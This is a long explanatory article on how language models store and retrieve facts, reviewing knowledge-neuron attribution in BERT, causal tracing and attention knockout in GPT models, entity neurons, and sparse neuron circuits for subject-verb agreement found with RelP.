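Dai and colleagues studied BERT, whose 12 layers contain 36,864 neurons in total. BERT fills in blanks using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. The prompt leaves out the answer, as in "The capital of Ireland is __". The data covered 27,738 facts and 34 relations, with an average of 8.6 differently worded prompt templates per relation.

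The search gives every neuron a score at the position of the blank. Let a be the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and let P(z) be the probability of the right answer when an experimenter sets that activation to z. The score is

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. This is the method of integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. In practice, Dai and colleagues averaged the slope over 20 points between zero and the normal activation.

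Averaging matters because a probability levels off as it approaches 100 percent. Suppose the right answer's probability is σ(z − 2), where σ is the logistic curve and z is the neuron's activation, normally 6. The probability is 98 percent at the normal activation and 12 percent with the neuron at zero. The curve is almost flat at the normal activation, so multiplying activation by gradient gives a score of only 0.11. Integrated gradients give 0.86, the full difference between the two probabilities. Because the formula changes only one neuron's activation, the integral always equals P(a) − P(0), the drop in probability when that neuron is set to zero.

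For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than 20 percent of the highest score. Some of these might reflect the wording of the prompt, so they kept only neurons that met this threshold for most of a fact's paraphrases. They started with a cutoff of 70 percent of the paraphrases and moved it in steps of five points until the relation's facts averaged between two and five neurons each. The overall average was 4.13, but because they adjusted the cutoff to reach this range, that figure doesn't measure how many neurons a fact depends on.

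### Comparison with the most active neurons

For the baseline, Dai and colleagues used the activation itself as the score and otherwise followed the same steps.

| | Chosen by integrated gradients | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
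| Change in the answer's probability after zeroing | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability after doubling | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation, web texts with subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation, web texts with the subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Average activation, random texts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The highly active neurons barely affected the answer. They were almost as active on random text as on text about the fact, and nearly half of them were the same for two facts with different relations. An explanation based on them would include many of the same neurons for Ireland's capital and for a musician's record label.

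The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method of choosing neurons by activation, because requiring a neuron to be highly active on most paraphrases favours neurons that are active on nearly any input. The most active neurons on a single prompt might include some that are more specific to it. A larger group might also have had more effect than four neurons did.

Removing these neurons was almost bound to lower the answer's probability, because the search picked neurons whose removal has that effect. The 29 percent drop is also relative, so an answer with a probability of 60 percent would fall to about 43 percent and could easily remain BERT's first choice. The doubling experiment and the activations on web texts are better evidence, because neither was used to choose the neurons.

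Calling a neuron a "knowledge neuron" implies that it affects the model's answer, is specific to one fact, and stores that fact. A neuron could easily affect an answer without being specific to the fact or storing anything about it, yet people often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

### Does the neuron affect the answer?

Dai and colleagues also tried to replace BERT's answers by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the output vectors of the fact's neurons and adding eight times the embedding of a new answer. BERT's answer changed in 48.5 percent of cases and became the intended one in 34.4 percent. When they edited random neurons the same way, the answer changed in 4.7 percent of cases and became the intended one in 0 percent. Random neurons are a weak control because many are barely active on the prompt, so changing their output vectors makes little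 difference. Editing equally active neurons that the search had not chosen would have been a fairer comparison. The editing method also did poorly in two other models. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, its success rate in them ranged from 1.66 to 47.86 percent.

Suppression has had much larger effects in newer models. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tested models on questions that combine two facts, such as who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice. The experimenters located each fact's neurons with questions about that fact alone, then zeroed both groups while the model answered the combined question. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

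| Model | Both facts' neurons zeroed | Equally many random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.3% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 63.9% | 25.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 91.6% | 3.7% |

Strengthening the same neurons corrected 31 to 38 percent of the wrong answers. This is good evidence that the neurons affect the answer, because the questions differed from those used in the search and the models' actual answers changed. The result doesn't show that the neurons are specific to the two facts. They might help the models answer questions in general. To rule that out, the experimenters would have had to zero neurons belonging to other facts.

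A group of neurons can affect an answer without being necessary for it. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for facts that several separate groups of neurons can each express. They call these groups degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. They took the neurons that an attribution method had found for a fact, clustered them by the strength of the connections between them, and kept the clusters that gave the right answer a high enough probability by themselves. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's clusters lowered the answer's probability by 9.3 percent on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6 percent. Because the method selects clusters that can replace one another, these averages don't show how common this redundancy is.

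For facts like these, the model needs at least one of the clusters, but no particular one. A claim of necessity therefore has to cover all the clusters, and the search may have missed some. The same problem arises with whole layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that, in two models with 8 billion parameters, different sets of layers could retrieve the same fact.

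### Is the neuron specific to one fact?

In BERT, two facts with the same relation share 1.23 neurons on average, about 30 percent of the neurons found for a typical fact. One of the paper's examples also leaves it unclear whether the neurons respond to the fact or to the relation. The two neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 on a text that calls Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on one that calls it an iconic destination. Neurons that responded to any statement about a capital city would show the same contrast.

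The evidence that neurons are specific to a relation is stronger. Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that turned up most often for facts about places of birth and set their output vectors to zero. BERT's perplexity roughly doubled on prompts about places of birth and rose by 1.1 percent on other relations. Doing the same for places of work raised perplexity by 141 percent on that relation and by 10 percent on others.

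A neuron that is specific to a fact should also matter however someone words the question. The original search can't test this, because it discards neurons that don't recur across paraphrases. To measure how many recur, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, divided the number of neurons found for at least two paraphrases of a fact by the number found for any. In LLaMA3-8B, 77 percent of the facts were inconsistent under all three search methods. With Dai and colleagues' method, on average only 3 percent of the neurons recurred for inconsistent facts and only 16 percent for consistent ones.

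Erasing neurons had similarly narrow effects. When Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one wording of an inconsistent fact, the edit scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording but only 0.04 on the others. Zeroing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Chen and colleagues conclude that such neurons belong to a query rather than to a fact, and that the attention layers select which neurons to use.

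There is better evidence for neurons that are specific to a person or place. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it. For each entity, they compared each neuron's activation with its usual level on 399 generic prompts, then picked the neuron that deviated most strongly and consistently across prompts about the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, they multiplied the chosen neuron's activation by factors down to −3. For Barack Obama's neuron, this reduced a score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 entities, 131 had a neuron that passed a test of this kind.

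Yona and colleagues also replaced the entity's name in a question with X, gave X the average internal state for an entity, and activated a single neuron. They tested 109 questions for which the model ranked the right answer among its top five predictions when the name was present. The right answer was in the top five for 63.3 percent of these questions when they activated the right entity's neuron, and for 1.8 percent when they activated another entity's neuron.

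These interventions were stronger than removing a neuron or restoring its normal activation. A factor of −3 reverses the neuron's usual output and triples its size, and in the second experiment Yona and colleagues chose the best of several strengths, up to 200, for each entity. The effects were weaker or less consistent in the other models they tested. Still, the controls with other entities make these results better evidence of specificity than comparisons with random neurons.

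The results also suggest that activation can be informative once we subtract each neuron's usual level, which the activation baseline in BERT did not do. But these neurons aren't specific to single facts. The neuron found for Obama affects many facts about him, and the search found the same neuron for Madrid and for the football club Atlético de Madrid.

### Does the neuron store the fact?

Niu and colleagues applied the search to a rule of grammar to test whether what it finds is specific to facts. Their prompts came from pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, they identified one neuron for singular determiners and one for plural determiners. The search found the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. Zeroing that neuron also made words such as "two", "both" and "several" less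 probable, although the search had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those".

Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often precedes a plural. Niu and colleagues therefore think the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Suppression clearly shifted the probabilities, but it reversed BERT's choice between the two forms in at most 5.2 percent of sentences.

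The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the fact neurons, and the search narrowed them down about as well. So finding a few influential neurons for a prompt about Dublin is not in itself evidence that they contain a fact. They still might, because a model could store both facts and grammatical patterns in neurons.

Niu and colleagues also argue that changing a stored fact should change what follows from it. They tested this with ROME, a later editing method that alters the weights of a feed-forward layer. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. In tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, ROME made the requested change 96 to 100 percent of the time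 but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

This is partly a disagreement about what counts as knowledge. A model could store the link from Canada to Ottawa separately from the link from Ottawa to Canada. If so, ROME changed only the first. A stored one-way link would be enough to explain why a model predicted "Ottawa".

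In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that the most influential neurons in one layer don't store even that. The study covers the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and 3,072 neurons per layer. Balogh picked out 27 of the layer's neurons based on their firing patterns on Wikipedia text. Balogh calls them a routing circuit, and their activity indicates whether the layer is likely to improve the prediction or make it worse. Some of these neurons push the prediction towards common function words such as "the" and "in", and others suppress unsuitable candidates.

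Balogh then scored the layer's neurons with integrated gradients on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-ranked neurons belonged to the group of 27, compared with 0.18 for a random choice. Eight members of the group ranked in the top 20 on at least 16 prompts. If the neurons stored separate facts, we would expect different ones to rank highest for a prompt about Paris and a prompt about Jupiter. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points, with increases on 17 of the 20 prompts.

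Balogh's explanation is that integrated gradients measure influence, not storage. Suppose a model gives "Paris" and "the" a probability of 40 percent each, and all other words together 20 percent. A neuron that adds 1 to the logit of "the" lowers the probability of "Paris" to 24 percent. On a prompt about Germany, it could lower the probability of "Berlin" by the same amount. The neuron influences both answers but contains no information about either country, and removing it makes both answers more probable.

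The increase after zeroing is puzzling, however, because by Dai and colleagues' formula a neuron has a positive score only if zeroing it lowers the answer's probability. Either the top 20 included neurons with large negative scores, or zeroing the neurons together has a different effect from zeroing them one at a time. In the first case, the experiment removed some neurons that the original method would not have called knowledge neurons.

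Balogh's study covered 20 prompts and one layer of a small model, so it can't settle whether neurons in other models, such as BERT, store facts. In BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, so those neurons can't simply be a general group like Balogh's. BERT also processes the text after the blank. If a full stop comes next, "the" is a very unlikely answer, and neurons that promote it would matter less.

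Even in GPT-2 Small, the facts could be stored in earlier feed-forward layers. Balogh found that ablating attention heads lowered the right answer's probability by 1.4 points and concluded that knowledge arrives through attention. But attention can carry information that earlier feed-forward layers wrote to the residual stream. *ACE* (2025) reports that the final layers of Qwen3-8B also seem to generate the output rather than store knowledge, so a model's last layer may be a poor place to look for facts.

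### How defenders reply

Researchers who work with knowledge neurons accept some of these criticisms. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen and colleagues acknowledge limitations, citing Niu and colleagues among others, but still consider the approach valuable. They point to successful editing experiments as evidence that feed-forward neurons store facts. Hochman and colleagues note that the best places to edit a fact are often not where localisation methods find it, which weakens this evidence. *Knowledge Localization* responds to the criticisms by revising the theory. Accounting for how consistently neurons recurred across paraphrases improved erasure in LLaMA3-8B by 8 and 9 percent over two baselines.

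Many practical uses of these neurons don't depend on whether they store facts. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies Dai and colleagues' attribution method to social bias and strengthens the neurons it finds to make a model less biased. For this to work, the neurons have to influence the output, but they don't have to store anything.

Yona and colleagues describe their entity neurons as access points, which pass on the identity of a person or place so that the rest of the model can retrieve facts about it. Most of these neurons are in the first six layers. On this account, suppressing Obama's neuron disrupts recall because later layers no longer receive a clear signal of who the prompt is about, even if the facts are stored elsewhere.

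## How a fact reaches the output: Geva et al. 2023 and later tracing

In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes first, but the model has to produce the answer, "Apple", after the last word. Feed-forward neurons process each position separately, so anything they add about Beats Music at its own position can reach the last one only through attention. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this route in two models and found that much of the feed-forward computation happens at the subject, so a list of the most active neurons at the last token would miss it.

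### Causal tracing

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues had introduced causal tracing a year earlier to find which internal states carry a fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the method step by step. The experimenter runs the model normally, then repeats the run with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually ruins the prediction. A third run keeps the noise but restores one state, such as a feed-forward layer's output at one position, to its value from the first run. If noise lowers the probability of "Apple" from 60 to 5 percent and restoring the state raises it to 25 percent, that state has an indirect effect of 20 percentage points.

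States with large effects cluster in the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token and in the upper attention layers at the position of the answer. In a thesis on this research, *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models*, Meng calls factual recall a sparse, localizable computation in the feed-forward weights. But a restored layer output sums the contributions of thousands of neurons, so a result for a few layers doesn't imply that only a few neurons matter.

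### Blocking attention between positions

Tracing shows which states are enough to restore an answer. Geva and colleagues wanted to know how the information travels, so they cut connections instead, a method they call attention knockout.

An attention head at one position gives a weight to that position and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. Suppose a head at "by" gives "Beats" a weight of 0.1, "Music" 0.5, "is" 0.1, "owned" 0.2 and "by" itself 0.1. To block the subject, the experimenter sets the raw scores for "Beats" and "Music" to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The other three weights rise to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, because the total must still be 1. The last position then receives nothing from the subject and two and a half times as much from each of the other positions.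 This unusual mixture may disrupt the prediction in addition to any effect of losing the subject.

Geva and colleagues tested the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 28-layer GPT-J, with 6 billion. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts from CounterFact, a set of facts compiled by Meng and colleagues, all of which the model answered correctly. Information can bypass a block in a single layer, so they blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

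Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted token by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject, even when the sentence names the subject first.

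The 60 percent drop is partly an artefact, because both models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, and in many prompts that token belongs to the subject. With the first token left unblocked, the largest drop was 40 percent. A finer test in GPT-2 showed that the subject's last token matters. Blocking it typically cut the probability by 50 to 100 percent, and the prediction usually survived when it was the only subject token left unblocked.

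### What the feed-forward layers add at the subject

The residual stream at "Music" must therefore already contain useful information when later attention layers read it. Geva and colleagues projected the stream at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then measured the attributes rate, which is the share of these tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. It rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The average of a subject's token embeddings had a rate of only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J, so the models add most of these associations as they process the prompt.

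To find out which parts of the model add these attributes, the experimenters zeroed the updates to this position from ten consecutive layers. Removing the early feed-forward updates reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88 percent on average, while removing the attention updates reduced it by less than 30 percent.

The 88 percent is a fall in the attributes rate, which counts any associated word, and not a loss of accuracy. The right answer is usually not among the 50 tokens. When attention later delivered the answer, the answer's average rank in the stream at the subject had been about 1,000. Geva and colleagues also tested more directly whether the answer depends on the enrichment. They fed later attention layers an early version of the subject's stream, from before most of the enrichment, and attention then delivered the answer up to 50 percent less often.

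Geva and colleagues also looked at single neurons. For each subject, they took the 100 that contributed most in each of GPT-2's first 20 layers and read their vocabulary projections. For Beats Music, one of these was neuron 5488 in layer 20, whose top tokens include "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS". For the ice hockey player Brett Hull, neuron 5536 in layer 4 promotes "League", "Hockey" and "NHL". These examples were selected from 2,000 candidates per subject. Geva and colleagues didn't count how many of these neurons were relevant, and they didn't ablate them. The 88 percent figure is therefore for whole layers, and we can't credit it to neurons like these.

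### From the subject to the answer

While the feed-forward layers enrich "Music", the word "owned" has to affect what happens at "by". It seems to do so in the first few layers, where its activation-times-gradient score for this prompt is high. The score then fades, presumably because the last position has already taken in the relation. The subject's tokens stay relevant, on average, until about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Later researchers isolated the relation information at the final token and transplanted it into other prompts, according to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026).

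Once the last position, "by", holds the relation and "Music" holds the associations, an upper attention layer can read from "Music" and add "Apple" at "by". To see how often this happens, Geva and colleagues projected each attention layer's output at the last position onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top word was the model's final answer. The table gives the share of prompts where the two matched in at least one layer.

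| What the last position could not attend to | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The subject's tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All other tokens, including the last | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Everything except the subject's last token and the last token | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Attention therefore needs both the subject and the relation to deliver the answer reliably. It moves the answer from a rank of about 1,000 to first place, so it does more than copy the strongest word at the subject.

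Some of the knowledge may be in the weights of attention heads rather than in feed-forward neurons. Among the cases where attention delivered the answer, a head's weights already linked one of the subject's tokens to that answer in 30.2 percent for GPT-2 and 39.3 percent for GPT-J. One GPT-2 head, for instance, links "iPod" to "Apple".

### Looking for neurons at the wrong token

GPT-2 XL computes 307,200 neuron activations at every position. A five-token prompt therefore produces about 1.5 million, four-fifths of them before the last token. A ranking limited to the last token would leave out neuron 5488's activation at "Music", however much it contributes to the prediction. The search for knowledge neurons in BERT was similarly limited because it scored activations only at the blank.

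Neurons at the last position still contribute to the prediction. Feed-forward layers there had the final answer as their top word on 31.3 percent of prompts in GPT-2 and 41 percent in GPT-J. Some of these neurons may only respond to an answer that attention has already delivered and raise its score. Such a neuron could be very active, and removing it could even change the prediction when the top scores are close, but it wouldn't explain how the model connected Beats Music with Apple.

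Gradient-based attribution can address this problem. The backward pass runs through attention to earlier positions, so the method can score every neuron at every token with little extra computation. An explanation would then have to identify each neuron and the tokens at which it was active.

### Editing a fact somewhere else

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows where to edit a fact, as it should if it shows where the model stores the fact. They found that where tracing locates a fact doesn't predict where an edit will work, and that edits to other layers can change the fact too. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a course page from the group of one of tracing's inventors, concludes from this that many parameters and layers take part in recalling an association. Geva and colleagues cite the mismatch between tracing and editing as their reason for studying how models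 retrieve facts as well as where they store them.

The result is less surprising because the residual stream sums the contributions of different layers. Suppose layers 3 to 8 together add 4 to the score of "Apple" at the subject, and layer 15 adds nothing. Editing layer 15 to add 7 to the score of "Sony" may change the answer even though the original association is still there. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can override an answer, but it is poor evidence that the layer supplied the original one.

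The same is true of attempts to make a model forget. In the second of their two articles, Shone and Dunlap report that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead.

### Other models

The two sites that tracing found in early GPT models also appear in every language model that *Too Late to Recall* (2025) covered. They appear in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B too when the prompt shows the subject as an image. Three LLaVA models, which add vision to an existing language model, could not use their early feed-forward layers in this way for images, though the language models they were built on did so for text.

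The relative contributions of attention and feed-forward layers are less settled. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention contributes more than the feed-forward layers at the subject's last token in models based on Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found an early attention effect in Qwen, but the main effect was in the feed-forward layers. Different methods may explain the disagreement. The 2025 paper blocked each part's output, on the grounds that the older way of separating the two doesn't suppress attention enough, while the 2026 paper relied mainly on noise and restoration.

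Even where feed-forward layers dominate, the effect may come from several layers together. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. Restoring a single feed-forward layer had an effect of at most about 0.03. Eight such effects would add up to at most about 0.24, but restoring feed-forward layers 1 to 8 together recovered 0.781. Also restoring the attention output of layer 0 raised this to 0.943.

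The gap between 0.24 and 0.781 probably arises because restoring only layer 3 leaves layers 4 to 8 computing from a mostly corrupted stream and unable to build on what layer 3 wrote. Testing layers one at a time can therefore miss a joint effect, as can testing neurons one at a time.

Several mechanisms can also contribute to one answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the right answer. One mechanism might favour everything Italian and another all countries. Neither would identify the answer by itself, but only "Italy" would be favoured by both.

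### Athletes and their sports

These experiments locate the enrichment in a range of layers but don't show how the neurons in those layers carry it out. In 2023, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tried to work this out for one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They gave Pythia-2.8B, an open model, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football.

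The team first narrowed the problem to explaining about 50,000 neurons in five feed-forward layers. Two early attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 then turn the pair of names into a state from which a simple linear classifier can identify the sport. The team could remove most of the rest of the model without much effect, and the five feed-forward layers gave the right sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes.

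Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is enough to identify the player, because other people share each name. A single ReLU neuron could detect the pair. If each name adds 1 to its input and a bias subtracts 1, its activation is 1 when both names are present and 0 when only one is. In the simplest account, neurons like this recognise full names and write the sport directly. The team tested this account by measuring how much more a neuron responded to Michael Jordan than to people who share only one of his names, such as Keith Jordan or Michael Smith. The neurons that wrote the sport already had this extra response in their input, before the nonlinear function, so earlier neurons must have done part of the combining.

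Another hypothesis was that the early layers assign each full name an arbitrary code, and later neurons look up the sport for each code. Arbitrary codes contain no information about sport, so a classifier reading the early layers should do no better than chance on athletes it had not seen. But its accuracy improved throughout layers 2 to 4. The team rejected the strict version of this hypothesis, though they thought a looser version might be partly true.

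After six or seven person-months, the team essentially gave up, having failed to localise the lookup to particular neurons or even to one layer. In hindsight they didn't find this very surprising, since almost nothing about the name Tim Duncan implies basketball. A model that has memorised a list of arbitrary pairs may have no useful intermediate results to find, unlike one that calculates something. They recommended treating the early layers as a black box and studying the representations that come out. They also acknowledged that their 1,500 facts were too few to pin down the roles of 50,000 neurons.

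The entity neurons that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B seem to conflict with the view of Nanda's team, who considered a readable scheme like one neuron per person inefficient. The different models and the strong amplification may explain part of the difference. Even with an entity neuron, the rest of the model still has to supply "basketball".

### Facts spread over readable neurons

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied what the neurons involved in a fact contribute to the output, a less demanding task than reconstructing the lookup. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which agrees with the older evidence that facts are distributed. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that models recall facts through several interpretable paths.

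The newer result is compatible with the failure at Google DeepMind. A neuron's output vector may clearly promote basketball while the weights that make it fire for Michael Jordan, and not for Michael Smith, look arbitrary. The newer result makes it easier to read what the model recalls, but the lookup could still be a long list of exceptions.

"Related to the fact" is also a loose standard. One of the neurons that Geva and colleagues picked out for Mark Walters, an English footballer, promotes "midfielder" and "striker", but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds", so it is related to several other sports as well as his. A neuron for technology companies would fit the false statement that Samsung owns Beats Music about as well as the true statement that Apple does. A good control would show judges the sets of neurons behind two facts from the same field and ask them to match each set to its fact.

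Even if the labels pass that test, whether a few neurons explain the prediction depends on how the effect is divided among the neurons. Suppose 200 neurons each add 0.02 to the margin between the right answer and its rival, and nothing else makes a net contribution, so the margin is 4. Removing ten of them lowers the margin to 3.8 and the right answer's probability from 98.2 to 97.8 percent. An explanation that named those ten could describe each of them correctly and still account for only a twentieth of the margin.

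The whole group of 200 neurons, however, is less than a tenth of a percent of the neurons in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. If the group falls into a few themes, such as Apple products, music hardware and corporate ownership, a person could describe the mechanism in a sentence. An explanation by a small set of concepts is arguably what most readers want from a list of neurons, but it would still need to pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency, applied to whole themes instead of single neurons.

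## Subject-verb agreement and state capitals: circuits of about a hundred neurons

On a simple enough task, a few hundred neurons can account for nearly all of what the feed-forward layers contribute. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues searched for circuits of individual neurons, small sets that together produce a behaviour. They chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output, not by how active they were. They measured how well the circuits explain subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, then traced how the chat version answers a question that seems to need two steps.

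### Choosing between "is" and "are"

After "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. The benchmark has four sentence patterns, some of which put a second noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The sentences come in pairs that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural. For each pattern, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them.

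Their measure, m, is the margin, or logit difference, between the right verb form and the wrong one. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, M∖C all the neurons outside the circuit, and ∅ no neurons at all. In each case, the neurons left out are set to their average activations. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the average logit difference is 4.5 in the whole model and 0.5 with every neuron ablated. If keeping only the circuit's neurons gives 4.1, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.1 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5), or 0.9. If ablating only the circuit's neurons gives 0.9, its completeness is (0.9 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5), or 0.1. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Attention runs as usual in all four cases, so the scores measure only the neurons' contribution.

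### Activations instead of layer outputs

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues reported in *RelP* (2025) that in Pythia-70M, a small open model, about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the performance on agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Such results made neurons look like a poor choice, but Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons mistakenly treated the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output as its neurons. Those coordinates come after the down-projection (the matrix of output vectors). Using the activations that go into the down-projection instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

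In Llama-3.1-8B, a layer's output has 4,096 coordinates, and each is the sum of contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. A single neuron usually contributes to nearly all of the coordinates, so an experimenter who wants to keep its contribution has to keep thousands of them, along with the other neurons' contributions to them.

The nonlinearity favors aligning useful distinctions with single activations during training, but not with single output coordinates. If we rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted the weights that write to it and read from it, the output coordinates would change but the model would make exactly the same predictions. Rotating the activations would change the model, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves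 unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

Researchers call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that this is why the circuits shrank. Their scores fit this hypothesis, since activations had more extreme outliers than layer outputs, and it takes fewer large scores than small ones to reach a given total.

### How RelP assigns credit

With integrated gradients as the scoring method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP closed the gap. For a pair of sentences, it scores a neuron as

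(a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation on the original sentence and a′ its activation on the other one. A neuron that is equally active on both sentences scores zero, however active it is.

RelP computes the slope ∂m/∂a in a simplified copy of the model. The copy gives the same output on the prompt, but in the backward pass it treats three quantities as constants:

- the number by which normalisation divides the residual stream;
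- the factor σ(z) in Swish(z) = z × σ(z);
- the attention weights.

Freezing σ(z) avoids a misleading result where the Swish curve is flat. The curve reaches its minimum at z = −1.28, where its slope is zero, so multiplying input by gradient gives zero attribution to whatever produced z, even though the output is −0.28. With σ(z) frozen at 0.22, the slope is 0.22 and the attribution is −1.28 × 0.22 ≈ −0.28, which matches the output.

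Gated neurons need one more correction, the half rule, because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the residual stream. Suppose the gate's side is 4 and the input vector's side is 2, so their product is 8. The slope with respect to the gate's side is 2, which gives that side a credit of 2 × 4 = 8. The slope with respect to the input vector's side is 4, which gives that side a credit of 4 × 2 = 8 as well. The total is 16, twice the real output, so the half rule halves both credits to bring the total back to 8. Without it, credit would double at every gated layer on the way back, and a path through ten of them would get 1,024 times too much.

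One backward pass through the simplified copy scores all the neurons. Arora and colleagues tested every circuit in the original model, so a poor approximation could lead them to choose the wrong neurons but couldn't inflate the circuit's test results.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who developed RelP at about the same time, compared it with direct interventions on a task where the model must supply the correct one of two names. For feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary gradients. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. RelP treats attention weights as fixed, so a neuron's score leaves out any effect it has on where attention goes. A neuron that helped direct attention to "secretaries" instead of "cars" could be essential and still score low.

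On a benchmark of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues found that a simple gradient method did as well as RelP on average.

### The 200 neurons

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama-3.1-8B, roughly as good as circuits of the same size made from SAE features. A neuron at two token positions counts as two neurons. A five-token sentence has about 2.3 million neuron-position pairs, so the circuit contains less than 0.01% of them. The SAE circuits had some advantage because they could include a node for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

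The pairs make the search easier because they specify the difference to look for. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the search using only the original sentences and measuring each activation from zero. Activations still gave much smaller circuits than layer outputs, and RelP still beat integrated gradients. Both results also held when they tested the circuits with zero ablation. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, activations again gave far smaller circuits than layer outputs and came close to SAE features.

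They also inspected a larger circuit of 500 neurons for phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", the neurons were generally in the middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. At "cars", just before the verb, many were in the last few layers and related to the verb's form. One neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages.

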